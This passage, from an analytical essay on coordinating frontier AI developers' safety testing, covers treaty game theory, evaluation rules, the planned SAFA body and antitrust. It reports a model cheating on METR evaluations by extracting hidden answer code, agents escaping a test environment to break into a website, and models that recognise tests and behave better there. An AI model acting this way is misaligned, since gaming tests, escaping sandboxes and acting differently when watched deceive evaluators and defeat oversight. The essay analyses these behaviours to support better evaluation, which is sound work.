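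Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, anywhere from none to all ten countries join the treaty. The more robust finding is that a self-enforcing treaty among many countries achieves little of the possible gain unless that gain is small. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, got the same result from a model in which countries deal with each other repeatedly and can renegotiate.

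Renegotiation undermines the threat behind the compliance condition above. After a breach, both developers would be better off forgiving it than skipping the tests forever, so a developer thinking of cheating may not believe that cooperation would end. According to Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, full cooperation may be impossible among three or more parties who can renegotiate, however patient they are. Barrett adds that cooperation is often hardest when it would bring the largest gains, because deterring free riders then takes heavy penalties that also hurt the countries imposing them.

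Barrett also warns against reading too much into a good compliance record. Countries mostly comply with the treaties they sign, but they may sign only treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. The same could be true of the White House Accord if every signatory meets its deadlines for hiring auditors and forming committees. Barrett advises negotiators to work out what they can enforce before they set targets.

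The comparison with treaties is probably too pessimistic for developers in the same country, because their government could choose to enforce an agreement, while countries have no government above them. The comparison fits agreements between American and Chinese developers much better.

### Voluntary commitments with sanctions

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) are more optimistic in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. In their model, pairs of developers race towards a large prize. Safe development costs more and is slower, but unsafe development may end in a disaster in which the unsafe developer loses everything it has gained. Developers copy whichever strategies are doing well.

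If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the results depend on the probability of disaster:

- Below about 33%, unsafe development pays best both for each developer and for developers as a group.
- Between about 33% and 78%, developers as a group would do better to be safe, but most end up unsafe.
- Above about 78%, developers choose safety without any agreement.

The researchers then let developers commit to safety before each race. The commitment holds only if both agree. A developer that commits and then cheats is slowed down as punishment, either by an institution or by the other developer, which takes some loss itself. In the middle range, adding commitments makes safe development more common than punishment alone does. In the low range, developers that never committed can take risks without punishment, which the researchers consider an advantage because it avoids over-regulation.

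Developers in this model choose whether to join, but those who join and then cheat lose up to 1 unit of speed, which slows an unsafe developer from 1.5 to 0.5. No current AI pledge has a sanction of that kind. When punishing does a lot of harm to the punisher, some developers commit and cheat anyway. Developers using the strategy that does best in much of the middle range build unsafely whenever the other side refuses to commit. That removes the advantage of staying out, but at the frontier it would mean that careful companies release untested models because a careless one had.

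The model also includes only the developers' own gains and losses, so a 30% chance of disaster counts as worth taking. Hardly anyone who might be harmed would accept that risk. Its argument for leaving some risky development unpunished doesn't apply to dangers such as biological weapons.

### Honest developers who disagree

Even an unselfish developer may make a dangerous release. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who can each take a step that affects everyone, and who all care only about the common good. If each acts on her own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, because one person who underestimates the harm is enough. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner may well have paid too much.

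Suppose ten developers each have a similar dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is about 65%. A shared threshold reduces this risk by replacing ten private judgements with one rule. If all ten use the same test and it misses the danger 10% of the time, the chance of a release falls to 10%, but all ten may release their models when the test fails.

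*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that people who allow for their own fallibility hold back more and largely escape the problem. This seems right for a developer that knows how many others could act and how unreliable its tests are, but few developers can know both things. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity. People have often done good by acting without general consent. That is a better argument for letting a company publish a safety concern that others want kept quiet than for letting it release a dangerous open-weight model.

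### Do developers have reasons of their own to be careful?

In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg rejected a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for the industry to "pace the frontier". In a post on X, he argued that each lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to go at a safe pace. People won't want agents that don't do what they ask, he wrote, so labs have "a strong natural incentive to make their models more aligned". *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he also cited companies' liability for harm and said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking rivals to do the same. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia made a similar argument about market pressure.

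In terms of the payoff table, Zuckerberg claims that T is smaller than R, so a developer does worse by skipping the tests even when its rival complies. Askell and colleagues accept part of this. They say that markets, courts and regulators make companies careful in most industries, and they think this is the most likely reason drug companies don't race each other to the bottom on safety. They also acknowledge that coming second is sometimes an advantage, since a later entrant can learn from the leader's mistakes. Muse fits this view, if Meta's account is accurate, because the company waited and still reached the frontier. But one delay, described by the company itself, is weak evidence of what Meta would do if waiting meant losing the lead for good.

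Breaking its word also harms a company. A reader with experience of voluntary commitments in other industries objected when the Center for AI Safety's 2024 newsletter *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* claimed that companies can break them "without serious repercussions". A company that drops a promise looks untrustworthy to its staff and regulators, and it may face claims for deceptive advertising or misleading shareholders. These consequences lower T, though they did not stop xAI from releasing Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had promised to share.

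Zuckerberg's argument works best for harms that customers notice and suffer themselves. An agent that deletes its user's files will lose customers, but a model that helps its user make a pathogen is doing what the user asked, and the victims are other people. Customers also can't easily tell how safe a model is before something goes wrong. Liability is a limited deterrent too. A company can't pay out more than it has, so a catastrophe that would bankrupt it many times over deters it no more than one that would bankrupt it once.

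Some harm also happens before a model has any customers. Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom* reports that in July OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into a website. A company has good reasons to prevent this, but customers cannot punish the company by refusing to buy a model it has not yet released.

Coordination can help even when some parties don't take part. In Barrett's example, three countries out of ten raise the total benefit by half even though the other seven stay out. Shared testing could likewise reduce ordinary cyberattacks if only some developers took part, because each safer model removes some of the harm. According to the summary of Forlini's article, game theory shows that coordinated efforts are "doomed to fail if one party doesn't comply". That is too strong as a general rule, but it is closer to the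 truth for a catastrophe that a single model could cause. In that case, the value of an agreement among careful developers depends on how far behind them the careless ones are.

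## Writing the method so that a breach can be seen

An agreement without penalties relies on outsiders noticing when a company breaks it, which they can do only if the text gives them something to check. The 2023 White House commitments were so loosely worded that two careful readers scoring companies' compliance disagreed on about a quarter of the scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, avoids vague questions such as "Does it describe how the test was developed?" and asks for specifics, such as whether the report states that someone independently reviewed the answer key. Five people tried a near-final version on two real reports, and the researchers clarified the wording in response.

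### Eight things to fix

The table below lists what a shared method has to settle, with a vague clause from a real document and one possible rewrite for each. METR quotes the California law and the policies of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in its December 2025 comparison, and McCaslin and colleagues quote Anthropic. The two clauses from the EU's code of practice appear in *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The US framework is unpublished, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes its reported contents. The numbers in the rewrites are illustrative.

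| What to fix | Clause in a real document | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count | US framework: closed-source models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that present national security risks | Any model, open or closed, that took more than a stated amount of computation to train or scores within 5 points of the best released model on a named index |
| When testing happens | California's SB 53: review assessments when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally" | At each fourfold increase in training computation; before more than 50 staff use the model or it runs with internet access; and on the final version, 15 working days before release |
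| Minimum elicitation | EU code: "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods" | A version without refusal training, at the highest reasoning effort, with the memory and tools that customers get, and five attempts per task |
| Scoring | xAI: an answer rate of "less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries" | The model fails a conversation if it gives restricted information at any point in 20 turns |
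| Thresholds | Microsoft: "a meaningful uplift" to a medium-skilled actor | A model crosses the threshold if the upper end of the 95% interval for novices' uplift over web search exceeds 15 percentage points |
| Who decides | Google DeepMind: "the appropriate governance function" | The head of safety signs a written finding; if the chief executive overrules it, the board receives the reasons before release |
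| What is published | Anthropic in 2025: "key information related to the evaluation and deployment of our models" | On release day: model version, number of tasks, settings, scores with margins of error, and human scores for comparison |
| How departures are recorded | EU code: developers may use a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk | A public log of every skipped or changed step, with the reason and the name of the person who approved it; an unlogged departure is a breach |

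The rule on timing has to cover internal use because, according to Nolan, an unreleased model was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models.

Applying the threshold to the upper end of the interval gives developers a reason to run larger trials. Suppose 20% of novices complete a task with web search and 28% with the model. With 100 people in each group, the upper end of the interval is about 20 points, so the model crosses the threshold. With 400 in each group, it is about 14 points, and the model stays below the threshold. If the threshold applied to the measured uplift of 8 points, the developer would pass with the smaller trial and have no reason to pay for the larger one.

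Naming the decision-maker isn't enough either. OpenAI's policy gives the final decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, which is clearer than Google DeepMind's wording. But that person may accept "any residual risks", so an outsider would struggle to show that any decision broke the rule.

### Why developers need the same scoring rules

METR defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Sol's measured time horizon depends on how METR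 counts the runs in which it cheated.

| Runs in which Sol cheated | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a shared method set a danger threshold at 50 hours and had no rule on cheating. Two developers with identical models could then get opposite results without either one lying. One could report 11.3 hours and pass, while the other could leave out the cheating runs, report 71 hours and fail. The choice of rule on cheating also affects which developer appears to be ahead. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

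It isn't obvious whether a run in which the model steals the answer should count as a failure or a success. The model might also have been able to work the answer out, so counting the run as a failure may understate its ability, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. In a cyber evaluation, breaking into the test environment may be the skill the evaluator wants to measure.

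METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged that Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in capabilities. A shared method should state in advance what happens when a test produces no usable number, because otherwise a developer benefits from having a model that is hard to measure. The safest rule is to treat the model as not having passed. The rule should also allow a repeat with a corrected test, because the test itself may be at fault. METR believes that prompts and task wording also influence how often a model cheats.

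ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out for itself. Though not a safety evaluation, it shows how much a score can depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

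OpenAI used the 99.9% figure on its launch page. Many news outlets then compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that its own coverage made the same comparison. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%.

OpenAI has a serious argument for its own setup. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Customers get these features, and an attacker would too, so a danger threshold should apply to the higher score, though the standard harness is better for comparing developers.

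The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the EU. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), similarly says that evaluators should grade every model's answers in the same way but may vary the prompts and settings to find out what each model can do. ARC Prize will now publish both results with labels, and a shared method could require the same.

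In a safety evaluation, a company hoping to stay below a danger threshold wants the harness that produces 62.7%, not the one that produces 99.9%, which it would want when advertising its model's intelligence. It could report the lower score truthfully.

The answer format can also change the results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 and its earlier o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. When they had to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had published results from the easier, single-answer version before the test's makers published their recommended method, so its report did not show o3's improvement over o1.

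Safeguard tests have the same problem. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic argued in November that evaluators should judge whole conversations and fail a model that responds inappropriately at any point. A model that gives restricted information in 3% of its replies would be within xAI's limit of 1 in 20 if each reply were scored separately. But it would fail about 46% of 20-turn conversations, assuming replies are independent.

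Scores can also change after publication. According to The Next Web, a Fortune reporter found that OpenAI had altered five figures in its Astra launch post. One was Astra's hallucination rate, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Last-minute changes to a model or its test setup can explain such revisions, but readers can't judge them unless the company states what it changed. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI suggests that companies do so.

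### METR's common elements, the EU code and STREAM

METR's list of common elements describes what twelve companies chose to put in their policies. The EU code sets out what its signatories should do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models. STREAM covers only what developers report.

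| | METR's common elements | EU code, safety chapter | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Nine of twelve policies address when or how often to test | Evaluation along the model's whole lifecycle | How much time the developer allowed for interpreting results before release |
| Elicitation | Seven policies address it | At least the state of the art, matched to likely misusers and expected use | Which model version, safeguards and techniques the testers used |
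| Thresholds | Nine policies have them | Measurable tiers, including one the model has not reached | Which scores would show or rule out a dangerous capability, and whether the developer set them beforehand |
| Decision | Nine policies have conditions for halting deployment, eight for halting development | Proceed only if the risks are "acceptable" | How the evidence supports the developer's conclusion |

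None of the three gives developers a common threshold. The EU code requires measurable tiers but lets each company define its own, and the definitions differ. In biology, the coding-model developer Magic sets its threshold at the point where a non-expert could make a viable pandemic agent with the model's help. A model can reach Microsoft's "High" level by giving meaningful uplift to someone with a science education. Google DeepMind compares the model's help with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI compares it with the tools of 2021.

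Some thresholds depend on what rivals do. One criterion in Meta's policy is whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Read literally, this makes it easier for Meta's model to pass once a rival has released an equally dangerous one. Google DeepMind may accept security that matches what other developers apply to similar models, so its standard could fall if theirs did. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 applies to how often a model answers restricted questions, not to what it could do without its refusals, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold and still satisfy xAI's.

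The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also exempts a developer from appointing outside evaluators if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The comparison rests partly on benchmark performance, so the choice of harness could help decide whether a developer qualifies.

STREAM has 28 criteria, each with a minimum standard and a standard for full credit. To meet the minimum for thresholds, a report must state whether a score is strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. For full credit, it must give the score ranges and say whether the developer set them before or after the test. Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria. At least one report met or partly met each of 16 criteria, but none met the other seven. No report included a sample question, full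 details of elicitation, or the results that would have proved its conclusion wrong.

The three reports came out before STREAM, so these gaps were not breaches. The gaps still show how far even relatively open companies were from reporting enough for outsiders to check their tests. STREAM's first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report could meet the standard even if the evaluation behind it was badly flawed.

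### Rules that most developers cannot read

The rules of the US framework made under the June 2026 executive order are secret. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by early July the government was negotiating with companies over benchmarks, timelines and access to new models. Nolan reports that the companies at the White House meeting in August agreed to the resulting framework, but the administration did not plan to publish it, and only a handful of companies attended the briefing. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using benchmarks that may be classified.

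A developer that wasn't at the briefing cannot tell whether the framework covers its next model, run the right tests in advance, or show customers that it followed the rules. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that even there, neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, and companies that work with them were unsure whether they could submit one. Journalists and researchers also can't spot a breach when they don't know what a company agreed to. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy non-profit, wrote that the rulebook doesn't work if only tech companies know what's in it.

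The government has good reason to keep its cyber tests secret. If it published them, developers could train models on the questions, and attackers might learn something useful. That reason doesn't extend to the definition of a covered model, the deadlines or the name of the official who decides. Under STREAM, a developer can withhold sensitive details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body in its report. The US government could likewise publish its rules and keep its tests classified.

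### Precise rules and broad principles

Precise rules go out of date. Under the EU's AI Act, a model counts as posing systemic risk, unless shown otherwise, if its training computation exceeded 10^25 floating-point operations. In a statement collected in *AI Act Documents*, people who drafted the code's safety chapter wrote that they had assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the computing threshold, which covered a handful of models when the Act passed, might soon stop serving its purpose. Benchmarks can go out of date even faster. On ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%, so a 10% threshold set well above GPT-5.5's score would have been of little use by the time of Astra.

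Developers can also game precise rules by training on the test questions, choosing an easier answer format or keeping a training run just below the computing limit. The International Network recommends keeping questions private and reserving some, typically 20–30%, for the final test, so that nobody sees them while adjusting prompts. This makes gaming harder only if the developer doesn't control the reserved questions.

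A principle such as "state of the art" doesn't go out of date in the same way, but it is very hard to check. The Future of Life Institute compared the EU code's elicitation duty with what eight developers reported. Anthropic, for example, reported flexible limits on how much text a model could produce in cyber evaluations, and results from five attempts per task in weapons evaluations. A reader can't tell from the code whether these steps are state of the art, so two companies could put very different amounts of effort into elicitation and both claim to comply.

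The method should probably combine a broad principle with precise, dated rules. The principle might be that developers must test what a capable attacker could get from the model, and the rules would set this year's minimum. A developer that knew the rules missed a danger would still have to test for it and record how it did so. Each rule should have a review date but stay in force until the parties agree on a replacement. If a rule expired automatically, a developer could escape it by blocking its replacement. Developers would still argue about the principle, but an outsider could check whether they had met the minimum.

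### Models that recognise the test

No wording of the method can guarantee that a model behaves in a test as it does in use. METR observed that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. The International Network warns that a model may change its behaviour when it sees signs of a test, and may recognise a test without saying so. Researchers can't yet reliably measure this unstated recognition.

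Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of test tasks as tests and always follows its instructions in those. It will misbehave in only 0.5% of test tasks. Evaluators who run 100 test tasks then have about a 61% chance of seeing no misbehaviour, compared with less than 1% if the model never recognised a test. Its developer could follow every rule in the method, publish everything and still release a model that misbehaves in 5% of real tasks.

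A method can make it less likely that a model recognizes a test by requiring tests that resemble real work. It can also require developers to report any sign of recognition next to the score, and to disclose whether they trained the model to change its written reasoning. METR praised OpenAI for avoiding such training, because it puts pressure on a model to conceal its intentions.

A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested. A low score or a clean record is weaker evidence, because a model that recognized the test may have held back. A failed test should therefore be enough to require safeguards, but developers should never remove them because of a pass alone.

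METR found Sol's cheating and concealment partly reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators can't rule out that possibility with traditional testing before release and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

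## Bringing developers in and dealing with those who stay out

Even a well-written method covers only the developers that adopt it, and no current agreement covers every developer near the frontier. Anyone running a shared method has to recruit the developers that matter most and plan for those that refuse.

### Ways to widen membership

A conditional pledge takes effect only when enough rivals have signed it. Treaties use the same device. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals came into force only once eleven countries, accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. In the two-developer game described earlier, a developer that complies alone gets 0. It risks nothing by signing a conditional pledge, because if its rival refuses, neither is committed and both get 1, as they would have without the pledge. If the rival signs and both comply, both get 3.

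The pledge removes the fear of complying alone but not the temptation to cheat, since a signatory that secretly skips the tests still gets 5. It may also never take effect, because any developer can block it if all of them have to sign. In Barrett's example, each of the ten countries gains far more if all of them join than if none does, but an "all or nothing" rule may not persuade everyone. The other nine would still gain by going ahead without a country that refuses, so that country can expect them to do so.

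The number of signatures is a poor trigger for AI, where the closest rival's signature matters more than those of ten developers a year behind. A better trigger might be signatures from every developer within six months of the best score on a named index. The parties would have to recheck the list of these developers often. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models much sooner than many people had expected.

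OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating something similar on a small scale. Under the proposed contract, each would let the other test its commercial models for vulnerabilities, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary of September's news. Neither would have to give access unless the other did. But the contract would cover models already on sale, so it would not delay a dangerous release. A small developer would also have little to offer in such a swap.

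Organizers can also reserve benefits for members. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage. This would attract a developer that builds on other companies' models or sells mainly to Americans, but would do less to attract Moonshot, which has its own model and a large home market. Withholding some benefits would also be dangerous. For example, if members discovered a flaw that let attackers take over AI agents, keeping the warning from outsiders would hurt the outsiders' customers.

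Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggests prestige as a benefit of joining. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* would give the title "Frontier Lab" to any organization whose model meets certain capability benchmarks. A developer would therefore earn the title for a powerful model even if it failed its safety tests. The title would be a better reason to join if developers lost it for not following the shared evaluation methods.

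Tiered requirements spare small developers the full burden of membership. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, including those from startups and universities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, proposes tiers in which a model's assessed risk determines how openly its developer may release it. The paper found no commonly adopted standard for making that decision.

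Tiers fail when they are based on something other than danger. Tiers based on company size, for example, can exempt a company with twenty staff that fine-tunes a downloaded model for cyberattacks. Tiers that move with the frontier can also exempt dangerous models. Suppose the method covers any model within 5 points of the best score, and the best score rises by 10 points in a year. A new model that matches last year's leader is then exempt, although it can do just as much damage to a hospital's computers. A method with a moving cutoff therefore also needs a fixed one, which the parties should raise only when defences have improved.

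Joining is cheaper when developers share the cost of designing tests. Suppose a biology trial costs $800,000 to design and $200,000 to run on each model. A developer working alone pays $1 million to test one model, but if ten developers split the design cost, each pays $280,000. For a company with revenue of $20 million, the bill falls from 5% of revenue to 1.4%. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a new body, the Appia Foundation, that plans to write open specifications for assessors and make evidence from one assessment easier to reuse in another.

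Cheaper tests won't bring in a developer that stays out because it fears a delay or an embarrassing result. Because the tests share a design, any flaw in it would affect all ten developers.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The most ambitious attempt to organize developers began in July 2026, when Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing a US standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that oversees American stockbrokers. He said he wanted it operating "before year-end" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He stepped down as head of Google DeepMind in August and is now its chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

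The idea had unusually broad support. Kahn lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft among its backers and notes that Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Even David Sacks, who has generally opposed AI regulation, saw merit in it. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer who now runs a safety research non-profit, objected that a voluntary scheme needs a precise plan for becoming mandatory.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei's 12 September essay on pacing the frontier, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the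 companies intended to go ahead without government oversight. The body's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal oversight. A draft executive order to create a federal oversight body failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three companies to find a consensus in the industry before the government got involved.

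| | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government role | Federal oversight | None at first; some company representatives still hope for a relationship later |
| Which models | Any above the body's benchmarks, from any country, open or closed | The body would set benchmarks; the companies had not settled who could join |
| Testing | The body tests models, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Support for outside testers; undecided whether SAFA would also test |
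| Timing | Voluntary review up to 30 days before release | Standards for testing before release |
| Other work | Encourages model cards, security and safety research | Rules for reporting incidents, qualifications for auditors, guidance on what earlier voluntary promises require |
| Consequence of failing | Eventually, no deployment in the US market | No stated enforcement powers |

The timing rule's "up to 30 days" sets only a maximum, so a developer could comply by handing over its model the day before release. A fixed minimum would give the testers time to find problems.

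The dispute over testing is partly about money. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already tests frontier models. Some members of the working group think it lacks the resources to test them thoroughly and want SAFA to run more tests, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. CAISI's director also resigned in July after about three months, Kahn reports. If SAFA tests models itself, it will depend on money from the companies it tests. Otherwise, it will have to rely on outside testers, and there may be too few of them.

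One news aggregator is probably mistaken in stating that SAFA launched in October 2026. The Information's sources, on whom the other reports rely, expected a launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In late September the working group was still listing possible leaders, some of whom it had not yet approached. It had not agreed on who would belong to SAFA or whether SAFA would test models. SAFA could have been announced in October, but it would have been surprising for it to be operating so soon, and none of the reports based on those sources describes it as operating.

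According to 李, Meta and many developers of open models will probably not be in the first round of assessments, although SAFA's standards could cover them later if their models reach its benchmarks. Meta's absence would be a serious gap, since it had caught up with the frontier by October. It would also mean that three companies write the benchmarks that determine when their competitors need testing.

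李 also cites a person who worked with the Frontier Model Forum and doubts that new organizations solve the problem. This person said companies and policymakers sometimes create them to respond to public concern about a risk. All three of SAFA's founders already belong to the Forum. SAFA would add something if it set a common threshold or ran a common test, since the Forum's members have not yet agreed on either.

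### Antitrust law

US antitrust law bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to use a shared test is unlikely to break that law, but an agreement to hold back new models resembles one to limit output, which courts treat much more severely. In his September essay, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver that would let frontier developers coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", according to Fladgate.

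The companies could reply that they don't need a waiver, and they are acting as if they don't. OpenAI and Anthropic went on negotiating their testing contract, and the work on SAFA continued after Ferguson's warning. Competitors in many industries write technical standards together. A 2004 US law limits the damages a standards body can face if it notifies the authorities and follows open and balanced procedures. But the law doesn't protect the companies that take part in the body, and a body run by three companies for themselves might not qualify. Developers can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan.

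This reply is convincing for shared tests, common scoring rules and incident reports, but much weaker for joint pauses. Hassabis's proposed body could coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers, and a conditional pledge to delay releases ties each company's schedule to its rivals'. SAFA would start without federal supervision, which might have given such arrangements some legal protection because US courts have sometimes held that securities regulation displaces antitrust law.

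Keeping testing separate from decisions about release can reduce the legal risk. The parties would agree on the test and publish it for anyone to use, and each developer would then announce its own rule for handling a bad result. They would have no reason to exchange prices, customer lists or launch dates. But a developer that delays a release would have no promise that its rivals will also wait.

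### Rules that only incumbents can afford

The other objection is that the largest developers are writing rules their smaller competitors can't afford to follow. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but asked who writes them and whose interests they protect. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, whereas startups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

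AI Central, a newsletter critical of the large developers, makes the same charge against the White House Accord. It argues that the signatories already have everything the Accord asks for, so if Congress turned the four layers into law, only their competitors would have to pay for new teams and auditors. The first claim looks overstated, since the December deadlines for an internal team and an auditor would have been unnecessary if every signatory already had both. The second is more plausible, because a board committee and a hired auditor cost about the same whether a company has fifty staff or fifty thousand.

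Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier partly answers the objection, and he would give open-source representatives seats on the board. A company that trains small models for hospitals would pay nothing. But the exemption doesn't help a mid-sized developer that is about to cross the frontier threshold and had no say in setting it. Gomez has an interest of his own, since Cohere's safety framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues graded. But Cohere signed the Paris call, which asks developers to accept independent evaluation, so its objection can't simply be a refusal to let others test its models.

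The founding group would make the method fairer by publishing drafts, giving developers outside the group a vote on thresholds, and charging fees in proportion to revenue. It should not exempt small developers from tests for catastrophic dangers, because a catastrophe would harm its victims just as much if a small developer caused it. Larger members' fees could pay for those tests.

### Who the outsiders are and how far behind they are

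Outsiders include developers of open-weight models, Chinese laboratories, and American companies that could join but refuse. The groups overlap, since Chinese companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot make several of the best open-weight models. A company can also take part in one agreement but not another. Anthropic, which signed both the Accord and the Paris call, chose in September not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing before release. Fladgate describes this as a first for a major model.

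Researchers usually measure how far behind a model is by finding its score and asking when a closed model first reached the same score.

| What researchers measured | How far open-weight models trail closed ones |
|---|---|
| General capability, since January 2026 (Epoch AI, May 2026) | 4 months on average |
| Cyber tasks (AISI) | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Cyber tasks (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 6 to 7 months |
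| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI, September 2026) | About 7 months |

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, based the 4-month figure on an index that combines many benchmarks. The October figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, along with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The two cyber figures come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap has widened since AISI measured it.

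### What a lead of four months allows

Suppose a careful developer finishes a model with a dangerous capability, and the best outsider will have an equally capable model in 4 months. If the careful developer spends 2 months testing before release, it still releases 2 months before the outsider. If it delays release for 6 months because the model failed the tests, the outsider releases 2 months before it. The table gives the remaining lead in months, with a minus sign where the outsider releases first.

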